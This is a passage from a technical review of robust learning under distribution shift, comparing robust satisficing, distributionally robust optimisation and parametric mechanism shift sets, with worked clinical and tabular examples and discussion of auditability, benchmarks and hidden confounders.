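Robust satisficing, which Long and co-workers proposed in 2023, needs no radius. The user specifies an acceptable expected loss τ, somewhat above the lowest loss achievable on the training data. The method then finds the decision x with the smallest k for which

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f(x,z)]\le\tau+k\,W(P,\hat P_n)\quad\text{for every distribution }P.$$

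Here f(x, z) is the loss of decision x when the data take the value z, and P̂ₙ is the training sample. Every distribution is allowed, but the loss may exceed τ only in proportion to the distribution's distance from the sample.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive upper bounds on how much worse a decision does under a new distribution than the best decision for that distribution. All the bounds share a term for the difference between the lowest achievable losses before and after the shift, and sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n. They differ in two other terms:

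| Method | Effect of the shift | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | L × distance to the new distribution | None |
| DRO with a Wasserstein ball of radius r | L × distance from the ball to the new distribution | How much the loss of the best original decision can rise within the ball |
| Robust satisficing | k × distance to the new distribution | The extra training loss that τ permits |

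L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data move, and k is never larger than L. A larger radius brings the ball closer to the new distribution, and a larger τ lowers k, but both increase the loss accepted in exchange for robustness. The bounds require a finite L, so they do not cover error counts, which change in jumps.

In one example, the loss is |1 − xz| and z is always 1 in training. Ordinary training gives x = 1, while robust satisficing with a permitted extra loss of 0.6 gives x = 0.4. If z then moves from 1 to 4, the loss rises from 0 to 3 with ordinary training but stays at 0.6 with robust satisficing. DRO also gives x = 1 for any radius below 1, so a positive radius does not always change the decision.

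When the size of a shift is known but not its direction, the analysis by Li and colleagues favours DRO with the radius equal to that size. The ball then contains the new distribution, so the shift term vanishes. For robust satisficing, they use the same information to set τ to the highest loss of the ordinary decision within the ball. The two methods then give up the same amount for robustness, up to sampling error, but robust satisficing still has its shift term. They simulated 500 random shift directions for a shop ordering two products, where shortages cost 3 and 5 per unit and each unsold unit cost 1. Overall, DRO had a lower loss than robust satisficing, which did worse than ordinary training.

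The advice changes when the user knows the direction of the shift but has to guess its size. Robust satisficing has the better bound, up to sampling error, if the guessed size is at most 1 − k/L times the true size. If k is half of L, the guess must be no more than half the true size. If the guess is correct or too large, the bounds do not show which method is better, because DRO's bound has no shift term but a larger penalty for robustness.

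In an application to stocking ten stores before a rise in demand, how well DRO did depended on the price of advance orders and the guess of the rise. When advance orders were cheap and the guess was far too low, robust satisficing had a lower total cost than DRO. If the guess was instead too high, DRO bought so much stock that it cost more than ordinary training. As advance orders became more expensive, DRO ordered more cautiously and could cost less than robust satisficing.

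These comparisons rest on upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller loss. The two-product simulations also used a narrower set than the theory. A full Wasserstein ball leads to the same order as ordinary training for that loss, so Li and colleagues restricted the ball to normal distributions with a shifted mean. That is a parametric shift with two parameters, so the result is evidence for setting a bound on δ from a known size.

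### Past shifts and expert judgement

Data from several sites can show how large past shifts have been. In the sepsis study, the two hospitals' rates of lactate testing differed by about 0.9 in log-odds. A single pair of hospitals gives little evidence of how far the next one will differ. If a tenth shift is equally likely to hold any rank by size among nine past shifts and itself, it has a one in ten chance of being the largest. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) uses a similar idea to predict how an effect measured at one site will carry over to another. It uses other sites or hypotheses to calibrate the strength of changes in P(Y | X) relative to changes in the inputs, and builds prediction intervals from the resulting quantiles. In its hardest case, neither the sites nor the hypotheses overlap with those used for calibration.

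Past shifts are a poor guide when something happens for the first time. At the retailer that Duan and colleagues studied, no promotion before "buy one, get two free" had offered a discount of more than 20%, so calibrating against earlier promotions could not have shown how customers would respond.

Experts can supply probabilities instead of a radius. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) converts estimates of how likely each feature is to stay the same into transport costs for a Wasserstein ball. If an expert is 90% sure that a lab value will move by no more than 0.5, moving it costs −log(0.1)/0.5, or 4.6 per unit. If the expert is 90% sure that a yes-or-no entry, such as whether a patient was tested, will stay the same, changing it costs log 9, or 2.2. Changing that entry therefore costs as much as moving the lab value by about 0.48. With a plain Wasserstein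 ball, the analyst has to choose this ratio. The paper reports strong performance under shift even when the estimates are imprecise.

Thams and colleagues propose refining the set repeatedly with the help of experts. Each time, the analyst finds the worst shift, shows the experts the resulting testing rates and loss, and narrows the set if they find the rates unrealistic. In their example, the unrestricted set has a worst-case accuracy of 16%. Limiting the extra change for ill patients to ±1 raises this to 50%, but the worst hospital then tests nobody. The final set allows only a common change that lowers the overall testing rate by at most 20 percentage points (δ ≥ −1.05), and its worst-case accuracy is 69%.

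Each round raises the worst-case accuracy, so a team that wants its model approved has a reason to keep narrowing the set. Agreeing on plausible testing rates before anyone sees the accuracy would remove that incentive. It would also prompt the experts to consider the reversing hospital, which the final set excludes by assumption.

### Reporting a curve over sizes

When nobody can justify one size, an analyst can report the worst-case loss at several. Duan and colleagues recommend stress tests under simulated shifts, with average results reported alongside the worst case. For the testing example, two curves show how much the form of the shift matters:

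| Largest change in log-odds | Worst-case accuracy, same change for everyone | Worst-case accuracy, separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 66% |
| 1 | 69% | 56% |
| 2 | 61% | 37% |
| 3 | 55% | 25% |

A buyer who expects testing to rise or fall for everyone together can tolerate a large error in the size of the set, because accuracy is still 61% even with a change of 2. The size matters more if testing may change differently for healthy and ill patients, because the model is then slightly better than a coin toss with a change of 1 but much worse than a coin toss with a change of 2.

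The far end of a curve is usually the least reliable, because estimates from the original data get worse as the shift grows. This happened in the face-image experiment.

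## Whether people can read and check the set

A curve of worst-case results over shift-set sizes is useful to a buyer who understands what changes along it and can check the numbers. A shift set can be interpretable without being auditable, and vice versa. It is interpretable if a domain expert can say what real-world change each member represents. It is auditable if an outsider can rebuild the set, recompute the worst case and challenge the bounds.

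Suppose a vendor claims that the laboratory-testing model is right for at least 50% of patients in any subpopulation that makes up half of the data. An outsider with a list of the losses can confirm this in minutes by averaging the worst half. But no doctor can say what would have to happen at a hospital for all its patients to resemble that half. Another vendor claims 69% accuracy even if doctors order somewhat more or fewer tests for everyone. A doctor can understand this claim, but nobody outside the company can check it because the vendor keeps the range of testing rates secret.

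### Reading and rebuilding each kind of set

Free reweighting is the easiest set to rebuild, because the losses and the share q define the whole calculation. Any threshold η in the dual formula gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a vendor can publish the best threshold to prove that no distribution in the set has a higher loss than the reported worst case. But q is hard to contest, because a critic who thinks that another hospital lies outside the set has to compare how common every kind of patient is at the two hospitals.

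With a parametric set, the critic only has to count test orders. An outsider can also easily weight the records and average the losses to confirm that a reported shift is as harmful as the vendor claims, at least if the shift is moderate. It is harder to confirm that no other shift in the set is worse, because the search for the worst shift may stop at a local maximum.

Reweighting one conditional distribution has some of the strengths and weaknesses of both approaches. A doctor can see which mechanism changes, but each member of the set is a function that may treat every combination of age, illness and testing differently. An auditor has to re-estimate the expected loss and the threshold, and will get a somewhat different answer with a different machine-learning method.

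| Shift set | What an expert can read | What an outsider needs to recompute the worst case | What could contest the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reweighting | The smallest share q | The losses | A comparison of whole distributions at two sites |
| Known groups | The mixture of groups | The losses and group labels | Evidence that an important group is missing |
| One conditional distribution | Which mechanism changes | The losses, the variables W and Z, and two fitted functions | Rates at other sites, converted to q |
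| Parametric mechanism shifts | The new rates or averages | The losses, the relevant variables, a model of the mechanism, the shift function and the range of δ | Rates at other sites |

### The case for naming mechanisms

People without machine learning knowledge can help define a parametric set. A laboratory manager can say whether the share of healthy patients who are tested might fall to 12%. If the manager rules this out, a critic can respond with records from a hospital where it happened. The output is also readable, as with the list of changed probabilities in the face-image experiment.

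Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, make a similar case for forecasting. They want every test to state which failure it simulates, such as a surge in electricity demand during a heat wave, and to publish the parameters of that failure. They set four requirements for the parameters:

- A domain expert must recognise each one, as with the length of an event or the failure rate of a sensor. The step size of a mathematical attack on the model does not qualify.
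- Parameters must combine, so that a tester can simulate a demand surge and a sensor failure together without inventing new ones.
- They must describe a mechanism, including what triggers a change, how it spreads and how it fades.
- Difficulty must rise predictably with the parameters, so that testers can build a graded series.

The uniform change in test ordering meets the first two requirements, because each δ corresponds to one overall testing rate and the weights for several mechanisms multiply. It meets the third only in part, because it changes a mechanism if the causal graph is right, but δ does not show why doctors start testing less. The fourth requirement concerns the size of the change, and a larger change does not always do more harm to a particular model. For example, the laboratory-testing model does slightly better after a small increase in testing than after none. The share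 q fails the first and third requirements but does well on the fourth, because lowering q can never reduce the worst-case loss.

The evidence that people can read these descriptions is mostly examples that researchers interpreted themselves. Zhao and colleagues also claim that scenario parameters express risk in the language of operators and regulators, but they quote no regulator. This comparison draws on papers about methods and did not include a search for user studies or regulators' own texts, so it does not establish whether such descriptions improve anyone's decisions or whether any regulator asks developers to state the shifts they tested.

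### Describing the worst subpopulation afterwards

A supporter of free reweighting can reply that an analyst can find the worst subpopulation and then summarise it with a short rule, without naming a mechanism in advance. The rule is simple in the laboratory-testing example with q = 0.25, where about 53% of the subpopulation are untested ill patients, 37% are tested healthy patients with a lab value above −1, and 10% are tested ill patients with a value below −1.

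This description is accurate, but it only lists the model's errors. No change at a hospital would produce this subpopulation, because the hospital would have no untested healthy people and every ill patient with a test would have an unusually low result. A doctor who reads the rule can see that the subpopulation is impossible, which is useful, but still doesn't know which possible hospital to worry about. With more variables, a short rule will fit the subpopulation only roughly. An auditor should then recompute the loss for the patients who satisfy the rule, because that loss may be well below the reported worst case.

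Descriptions of this kind are more informative when an analyst has outcomes from two sites. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* presents SHIFT, a method that treats possible explanations as hypotheses and needs no causal graph. A domain expert first chooses the smallest subgroup size and the smallest drop in performance that matter. The analyst then tests whether any subgroup of at least that size had at least that large a drop because of a change in the inputs, and runs a separate test for a change in the outcome given the inputs. If a test finds such a subgroup, a short set of rules describes it.

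The next stage tests whether a change in only a few variables could account for the fall. For a change in the inputs, each candidate explanation replaces the distribution of the chosen variables and keeps the distribution of the other variables given the chosen ones. The null hypothesis is that the candidate explains the fall in every subgroup, to within the chosen tolerance. SHIFT flags the candidates that the data fail to reject. In large samples, it flags a correct candidate at least 95% of the time, but it may also flag a wrong one if there are too few records to reject it.

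In one case, a model that predicted unplanned hospital readmissions moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with few other sources of care. Its average accuracy fell by 6.1%. The test for changed inputs found that accuracy fell by 15.4% in a subgroup made up of 41.8% of the new patients. The number of emergency-department visits was the leading explanation for both kinds of shift, which suggested that its definition had changed. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently from their records. After they corrected it, the test no longer found a significant fall due to changed inputs.

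In a second case, a model of public health insurance coverage was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUROC from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating it only for the subgroup SHIFT had found, using only demographic variables, raised the AUROC to 0.748, though the confidence intervals of the two updates overlap.

Both cases show that an analyst can find a useful explanation without specifying a mechanism beforehand. But SHIFT needs outcomes from the new site, so it diagnoses a shift that has already happened. Before deployment, someone still has to decide which changes to test.

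### When a change in testing makes patients older

A parameter can be easy to read and still describe the wrong change. Thams and colleagues have a version of the laboratory-testing example with age, in which older patients are more likely to be ill and doctors are more likely to test them. To express their age scale in years, suppose that the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 20. Their formulas then give four kinds of patient:

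| Patients | Share | Mean age |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, untested | 53.3% | 47.3 |
| Healthy, tested | 19.5% | 52.2 |
| Ill, untested | 7.1% | 50.0 |
| Ill, tested | 20.0% | 54.9 |

An analyst might model a change in testing with the factorisation

$$P(Y)\,P(O\mid Y)\,P(L,A\mid O,Y),$$

where A is age, and replace only the middle factor. The change sounds right, because P(O | Y) is the rate at which doctors test healthy and ill patients. But the last factor fixes the ages within each row of the table. Suppose doctors start to test everyone. In reality, the healthy patients who used to go untested would keep their own ages, with a mean of 47.3. In this factorisation, they take on the ages of the healthy patients who already had tests, with a mean of 52.2.

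The mean age of all patients is then 0.728 × 52.2 + 0.272 × 54.9, or about 52.9. If doctors test nobody, the same calculation gives 48.1. By this calculation, a change in hospital policy raises the mean age of patients by about three years in the first case and lowers it by about two in the second.

The relation between age and illness changes as well. Ill patients are on average 4.9 years older than healthy ones in the original data, but only 2.7 years older when everyone has a test. Age therefore seems to predict illness less well at the new hospital, and some of the loss that the analyst attributes to testing comes from a change in this relation that wouldn't happen.

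The causal factorisation avoids this:

$$P(A)\,P(Y\mid A)\,P(O\mid A,Y)\,P(L\mid O,Y).$$

Replacing the third factor leaves the mean age at 50 under every testing policy. An auditor can look for this kind of mistake by comparing the averages of all variables that testing cannot affect before and after the shift. The auditor cannot do this check when the missing cause is not in the records.

A mechanism can also be wrong because the data pipeline changed rather than the population. In the example of customer loss at a music-streaming service from *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, a parameter called "lower activity" would describe the recorded inputs whether users were listening less or a failed merge of tables had set some of their activity to zero.

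Reweighting the old records assumes that the fall is real. When the actual cause was a failed merge that affected half of the records, reweighted estimates of the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) were off by an average of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for estimates that assumed no change. The paper recommends recording how the pipeline produced each value, for example whether the merge succeeded and how old the stored activity data were, so that engineers can tell the two causes apart.

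### Simulated drift and the breaking point

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) build a whole causal model from data, which they call a digital twin, and then change it step by step. An algorithm proposes a causal graph from patterns of independence in the data, and experts can forbid or require certain links. Linear and logistic regressions serve as the model's equations. To weaken or strengthen a link, the analyst multiplies its coefficient β by 1 + δ, generates new data and tests the classifier on them. The breaking point is the smallest change at which performance falls below a chosen limit.

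Before any change, the twin has to pass three checks:

- The covariances it implies must match the real ones, with a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) of at most 0.08. A value of 0 means a perfect fit.
- Each variable's distribution must resemble the real one. For continuous variables, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test must give p > 0.05, and for categories, a measure of association called Cramér's V must be below 0.1.
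- A classifier trained on real data must perform about equally well on real and generated data.

Lafrance and colleagues applied this to a survey of mental health among technology workers. The classifier predicts whether a person has sought treatment, and its most important input is whether mental health problems interfere with the person's work. In their scenario, people still report interference but increasingly treat themselves instead of seeking professional help, so the link between interference and treatment weakens. They set the limit at 70% precision, meaning that 70% of the people the classifier identifies as having sought treatment really have. About half of respondents had sought treatment, so random guessing would give a precision of about 50%.

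Precision started at about 78% and fell below the limit for good when the link had weakened by about 35%. In 50 repeated simulations, the average breaking point was 33%, with a 95% interval from 21% to 44%. Lafrance and colleagues treat the breaking point as a rough estimate because precision fluctuates within a single run. With 500 generated records per step, precision was 68% when the link had weakened by 15% and 72% when it had weakened by 35%.

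The breaking point is harder to interpret than it looks, because the same percentage weakening can change probabilities by different amounts. If answering "yes" to one question adds 2 to the log-odds of treatment, it can raise the probability from 50% to 88%, or to 79% after a 35% weakening. If it adds only 0.5, it raises the probability from 50% to 62%, or to 58% after the same weakening. An expert also needs these probabilities to judge whether a 35% weakening is plausible.

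Lafrance and colleagues also compared the simulation with standard tools. They weakened the links for the five inputs that the classifier relied on most, and work interference was the only one for which a weakening of 50% or less made the classifier fail. A standard measure of feature importance had already ranked this input first, with a score six times that of the next, so it would have identified the same weakness. But it could not have shown how much the link had to change before the classifier failed, or that the other four inputs were safer.

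One monitor for changes in the inputs raised an alert at 14 of the 21 steps. Lafrance and colleagues attribute these alerts to sampling noise. They must be right, because seeking treatment affects no other variable in their graph, so the scenario leaves the inputs unchanged. No monitor of inputs alone could have detected the shift.

The checks on the twin measure how well it fits the data from before the shift, so they cannot show that it responds correctly to a change. For example, if two normally distributed variables are correlated, a graph in which the first causes the second fits exactly as well as a graph in which the second causes the first, but the two graphs respond differently when a mechanism changes. The survey twin also had an RMSEA of 0.068, which passes the limit of 0.08 but would fail the stricter limit of 0.06 that Lafrance and colleagues say is common in psychometrics.

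Lafrance and colleagues repeated the simulation with three other graphs, one of which included a deliberately implausible link from treatment to an employer's benefits. The breaking point stayed between 30% and 40%. All four graphs kept the link from work interference to treatment, because the simulation has to weaken it, so this result is reassuring only about the rest of the graph. Each person answered the survey once, so the data cannot establish that interference comes before treatment. Lafrance and colleagues rely on the wording of the questions for that. The code is public, so an outsider can rerun the study with another graph or limit.

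### Reversing one association

A restricted reweighting can be as readable as a parametric shift if it changes a single, named association. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether classifiers of brain and heart recordings depend on how a hospital made the recording. If one device mostly records healthy people, a classifier may learn to recognise the device instead of the disease.

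Their test changes how often each diagnosis occurs with each device, but not how common each diagnosis or device is overall. Suppose that two devices each make half of the recordings, with 80% of recordings normal on device A and 30% on device B. The weights then are:

| Recording | Weight with no association | Weight with the association reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Device A, normal | 0.69 | 0.38 |
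| Device A, abnormal | 2.25 | 3.50 |
| Device B, normal | 1.83 | 2.67 |
| Device B, abnormal | 0.64 | 0.29 |

After the reversal, 30% of device A's recordings and 80% of device B's are normal. The overall share is still 55%. An outsider can reproduce this shift from a two-by-two table of recording counts by device and label. All four cells must contain some recordings, because reweighting can't add recordings to an empty cell.

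Mussabayeva and colleagues compare two simple classifiers that use the same pretrained network. They train one on data with the association and the other on data reweighted to remove it. They measure how much more AUROC the first loses than the second when the association reverses. If this excess loss is large enough, they try to remove the part of the network's output that carries the device information. They certify the removal only if it works better than removing random parts and keeps any loss of ordinary performance within a preset margin.

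| Test | Excess loss before removal | Excess loss after removal | Change in ordinary AUROC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings, first network | 0.197 | −0.001 | 0.000 | Removal certified |
| Brain recordings, second network | 0.225 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Removal certified |
| Heart recordings, ECGFounder | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 | Removal certified |
| Heart recordings, ECGFounder, devices with almost no association | 0.00007 | – | – | No dependence found |
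| Heart recordings, CLEF-Small | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 | Removal refused |

Mussabayeva and colleagues created the association in the brain recordings, so they knew that the test should find it. They processed each recording with three electrode references, which changed the signal while the patient stayed the same.

The heart recordings are harder to interpret because the two devices they came from differed in when and for whom the hospital used them. Both devices were in routine use, and results were normal in 82% of recordings from one and 29% from the other. A classifier given only age, sex and year of recording had an excess loss of 0.061, higher than that of the classifier built on ECGFounder. The label "device" is easy to read, but it covers differences in equipment, period and patients, so Mussabayeva and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the effect of the hardware.

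The tests also show why an auditor should examine behaviour under a shift as well as look for device information inside the network. This information was easier to extract from ECGFounder than from CLEF-Small, but the classifier built on CLEF-Small depended on it more.

### Low losses over narrow sets

A clear description can make a narrow guarantee more persuasive than it should be. A buyer who reads that accuracy stays at 69% or above when testing rises or falls for everyone may not notice that the claim excludes the hospital that tests sparingly. Thams and colleagues point out that even when the set covers the important changes, a small worst-case error does not show that a model is free of problematic behaviour. For instance, a medical-imaging model that relies on race may be ethically unacceptable even if its accuracy barely changes under small shifts. Mussabayeva and colleagues similarly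 limit their certificates to the association they tested.

Publishing the parameters lets outsiders see what a test leaves out, but it also shows developers what to prepare for. To address the objection that developers will tune their models to the published values without making them more robust in general, Zhao and colleagues propose publishing the parameters but keeping some combinations of values secret for the final test. They argue that hiding the parameters would only conceal such tuning. Secret combinations are a reasonable defence against tuning, but they cannot reveal a model's weakness to a mechanism that has no parameter.

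Developers can also choose the limits after seeing the results. Mussabayeva and colleagues set theirs in advance and rejected the removal for CLEF-Small because it could lower AUROC by up to 0.044, more than the 0.01 they allowed. If they had chosen a margin of 0.05 afterwards, the same removal would have passed.

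## Whether real shifts fall inside the set

Even if a developer publishes every limit of a shift set, the shift at the next hospital may fall outside it. To check whether it does, researchers need outcomes from at least two places or periods. Subbaswamy and colleagues had data from one pair of hospitals. Larger collections of pairs now exist for tabular data (records in rows and columns, such as census answers). Researchers can also use these collections to check whether the worst case in a set resembles any shift that has happened.

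### A study of 172 shifts

In *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on one population, such as the residents of one American state, and tested them on another. The August 2025 version covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of training and target distributions, and 45 methods in 90,000 configurations. The July 2024 version had five datasets and 60,000 configurations. The 2023 conference version, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, reported on 169 pairs in its main text.

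The August 2025 version confirms the earlier finding that outcome shift is the most common kind. In a 2024 talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong attributed the performance drop mainly to outcome shift in 80% of the 169 pairs. That share leaves out harmless shifts, because performance fell significantly in all of the pairs. The pairs also come from only seven settings, so many share a task and aren't independent evidence.

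### Separating covariate shift from outcome shift

The share depends on how one divides a fall in performance between the two kinds of shift. The method comes from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Let μ_P(x) be the expected loss at input x in the training population and μ_Q(x) the expected loss at the same input in the target population. To compare the two, the method constructs a shared distribution S of inputs that occur in both populations. The change in loss then splits into three parts:

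$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\mu_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_Q-\mu_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_Q]\big).$$

The middle part is outcome shift, since it compares losses at the same inputs. The parts on either side are covariate shift. The left part is large when outcomes are harder to predict on the shared inputs than on the training inputs. The right part is large when the target has new inputs on which outcomes are even harder to predict.

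To estimate the parts, an analyst trains a classifier to predict from a record's inputs which population it came from. Each training record is weighted in proportion to its predicted probability of coming from the target population, and each target record in proportion to its predicted probability of coming from the training population. Records that the classifier cannot confidently assign to either population therefore make up most of S.

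Namkoong gives examples from models that predict employment. When the training data contained only people aged 25 or under and the target was the general population, the drop in performance came from new inputs, such as older people. When the training data included older people but overrepresented the young, a substantial part of the drop came from changes in how common the shared inputs were, which reweighting can address. A model trained in West Virginia did worse in Maryland because of outcome shift, since it did not use education, which affects employment.

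The sparing hospital, where doctors test only half of the ill patients, shows how this method classifies a change in one mechanism. Suppose a simple model calls a patient ill whenever doctors order a test. At the original hospital, its error rate is 26.9% among both tested and untested patients, so changing the mix of the two doesn't change the overall error rate. At the sparing hospital, its error rate is 40.6% among untested patients, 35.0% among tested patients, and 38.4% overall.

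| Part of the increase in error | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Move from training inputs to shared inputs | 0.0 |
| Different losses at the same inputs (outcome shift) | 11.2 |
| Move from shared inputs to target inputs | 0.3 |

Nearly all of the increase is classified as outcome shift, although a parametric set can describe the change with two numbers. The 80% share is therefore evidence against sets that reweight only the inputs and keep P(Y | X) fixed, but not against sets defined by changes to specified mechanisms. It also does not identify which mechanisms changed.

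### Robust training on real shifts

Liu and colleagues find that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones on these shifts. The type of model and the tuning of its settings affect performance more than the choice of shift set or its radius.

Namkoong described an analysis of 10,000 DRO models behind this conclusion in 2024. It related performance in the target states to several choices:

- the type of model (decision trees, linear models or neural networks)
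- the distance that defines the set, and its radius
- whether the analyst tuned the model for average or worst-case validation performance

It also accounted for how much outcome shift each pair contained. Model type mattered most, and tree models did best. The effect of the shift set was inconsistent across two tasks, predicting whether people with low incomes have public health insurance and whether someone earns more than $50,000. Judging models by performance in the state where they did worst, the kind of measure that DRO should improve, did not make the results reliable either.

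This weakens the computational argument for free reweighting, which depends on a convex loss. An analyst who chooses a linear model to make the loss convex may lose more performance than the robust objective can recover.

Namkoong also found that the worst-case distribution of a DRO model trained on Californian data did not match the real target states. When the team trained two tree-based methods, LightGBM and XGBoost, on the worst-case distribution from a KL ball, performance in the worst of 50 states improved on the insurance task, but overall performance in the target states fell a lot.

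So training against a set may not help with a real shift, even when the set contains that shift. A large enough KL ball around California contains every state whose divergence from it is finite, so the guarantee holds for all of them. But training optimizes the model for the worst distribution in the ball, and the other states differ too much from that distribution for this to improve the model's performance on them.

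### TableShift

Standard models also did well on a separate benchmark. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) presents 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from finance, education, public policy, healthcare and civic participation, each with its own shift. According to *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data*, a 2024 thesis that includes the study, simple, standard models with low error on the training distribution were the most robust.

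Namkoong found that performance on the training population tracks performance on the target population only when covariate shift dominates. Otherwise, a buyer who picks the most accurate model on the training population may not get the best one for the target. Namkoong also argues that existing tabular benchmarks contain mostly covariate shift, based on the ratio of the deployed model's loss on the target population to the loss of the best possible model there. If those losses are 0.20 and 0.19, the ratio is close to 1, and the old relation between inputs and outcome still works well. If they are 0.20 and 0.10, the ratio is 2, and that relation has probably changed. Advice drawn from benchmarks with ratios near 1 may fail where outcome shift is strong.

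Changes over time are another gap. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) notes that TableShift emphasises differences between domains, while the newer benchmark TabReD trains on earlier records and tests on later ones. TabReD's creators argue that all tabular data are inherently temporal. A shift set calibrated on differences between states may therefore have the wrong shape for a model used in one place over time.

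### Parametric sets on the same shifts

These benchmarks mostly don't test parametric mechanism sets. The DRO models in Namkoong's analysis differ in distance and radius, and TableShift applies general methods for adapting to new domains. Few studies have tested a parametric mechanism set and a reweighting set on the same real shifts. The closest comparison so far is the voting study by Avery and colleagues, in which bounded structural equations did no better than KL balls for learning a policy. Thams and colleagues used generated faces, so every shift in their experiment had the form that their set assumed.

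An analyst with records from two sites can test the form of a parametric set by fitting δ to the new site, reweighting the old records with that δ, and comparing the predicted accuracy with the actual accuracy. At the sparing hospital, doctors test 38.5% of all patients. If the analyst assumes that testing changes by the same δ for everyone, this rate gives δ ≈ −0.59 and a predicted accuracy of 72% for the simple model that follows test orders. The model's actual accuracy is 62%. If there are enough records to rule out chance, this ten-point gap shows that the shift does not have the assumed form. Allowing separate changes for ill and healthy patients would make the prediction exact.

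A benchmark built this way would need records of the mechanisms, such as who ordered which test and why. Census data seldom include them.

### Learning the set from past shifts

Namkoong, who helped develop the theory of free reweighting, objects that researchers choose shift sets for mathematical convenience and leave the details to the user. He wants them to first study the shifts that occur, then choose a set whose form matches those shifts, and only then design an algorithm. He still considers DRO useful when a few terms can describe the real shift, as with fairness across demographic groups.

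One of the team's case studies trains a model of public health insurance coverage on data from Nebraska and applies it in Louisiana. The team found that income was the variable whose relation to coverage differed most between the two states. They then built sets in which the weights could depend only on coverage and a few chosen inputs, and trained support vector machines (a type of classifier) against them. If the chosen input is income, the adversary can make coverage more or less common among people with a given income. Performance in Louisiana varied a lot with the choice of inputs.

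A similar study of covariate shift trained models to predict income on people under 25 and tested them on older people in five-year age groups. The adversary could alter only the inputs that differed most between age groups. Again, performance depended heavily on which inputs the team selected.

Both case studies show that the form of the set matters. This is compatible with the larger analysis's finding that sets matter less than the type of model, because that analysis varied the distance and radius of generic sets, while the case studies varied which parts of the distribution could move. The case studies also kept the type of model fixed, so they cannot show whether a well-chosen set helps more than switching to decision trees would.

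The Louisiana study is partly circular. The team used outcomes from Louisiana to learn that income mattered, but anyone who has those outcomes could retrain the model on them. A learned set is more useful if the same relation has changed between many earlier pairs of states and is likely to change again in the next pair, because otherwise the set is fitted to a single shift.

Sometimes it is better to collect another variable. The team modelled income separately in California and Puerto Rico, then fitted a small decision tree to the difference between the two models on inputs that occur in both places. The tree identified occupations that require language skills, and the two places have different official languages. Adding language to the inputs of a model trained in California improved its performance in Puerto Rico. Part of what was an outcome shift for the old model becomes a covariate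 shift once language is an input.

### Hidden common causes

The missing language variable hints at a more general explanation. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that many real shifts come from an unrecorded variable U whose distribution differs between places. What the records show depends on what U influences:

| Causal structure | What stays fixed |
|---|---|
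| U influences the outcome, which influences the inputs | P(X given Y) |
| U influences the inputs, which influence the outcome | P(Y given X) |
| U influences both directly | Only P(X, Y given U), which the records cannot reveal |

In the last case, U is a hidden confounder, and a change in its distribution can alter the inputs, the outcome and the relation between them at once. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which Y rises with X in every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. Group DRO and two methods designed to learn invariant relations produced similar errors.

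A small example shows how this happens. Let U be 0 at one hospital and 4 at another of equal size. Within each hospital, X equals U plus noise, and Y equals X − 2U plus noise, with both noise terms having a variance of 1. The causal effect of X on Y is 1, but the pooled regression line is −0.8 − 0.6X, because the hospital with a higher X has a lower Y. An analyst can instead keep the causal slope and fit one intercept, which gives X − 4, or can add each hospital's average X, written E, as a further input, which gives X − 2E. The mean squared errors are:

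| Predictor | Training hospitals | New hospital with U = 8 | New hospital with U = 0 and X raised by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled line | 4.2 | 9.3 | 188.5 |
| Causal slope, one intercept | 17 | 145 | 17 |
| X and hospital average | 1 | 1 | 257 |

When the hidden variable changes, the causal slope does worst and the predictor that adapts to each hospital does best. This illustrates Reddy and colleagues' claim that invariant relations are not enough and that a model must learn relations specific to each environment. But the advantage depends on the average of X tracking U. At the hospital in the last column, X is higher for a reason unrelated to U, such as a different mix of patients, and Y rises with it, so the adaptive predictor makes the largest error in the table. Reddy and colleagues also recommend inputs that act as proxies for U, which may carry information that the hospital average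 does not.

Hidden confounding hurts the different shift sets unequally. A set that reweights only the inputs excludes a change in U, since P(Y | X) changes. A parametric set excludes it too, just as it excluded a change in the patients' unrecorded language. Free reweighting copes better. If the shift gives each value of U a weight w(U), the weight of a record is the average

$$w(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_P[w(U)\mid X=x,\,Y=y],$$

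which cannot exceed the largest w(U). If a hidden group grows from 10% to 20% of patients, its weight is 2, so free reweighting with q = 0.5 contains the shift whatever the group's inputs and outcomes look like. This protection ends when U takes new values. No capped set contains the hospital with U = 8.

Part of the evidence for this account is a benchmark by Nastl and Hardt, which sorted the inputs of 16 tabular datasets by their causal relation to the outcome. Reddy and colleagues report that models using all the inputs did better than models using only the causal ones, both on the training population and after the shift. Either hidden confounding or moderate shifts can explain this result. In the worked example of anchor regression, the causal slope predicted less accurately than least squares whenever the shift was small, even though the hidden cause never changed. Distinguishing the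 two explanations would require datasets in which researchers later recorded the hidden variable and could check whether it had changed.

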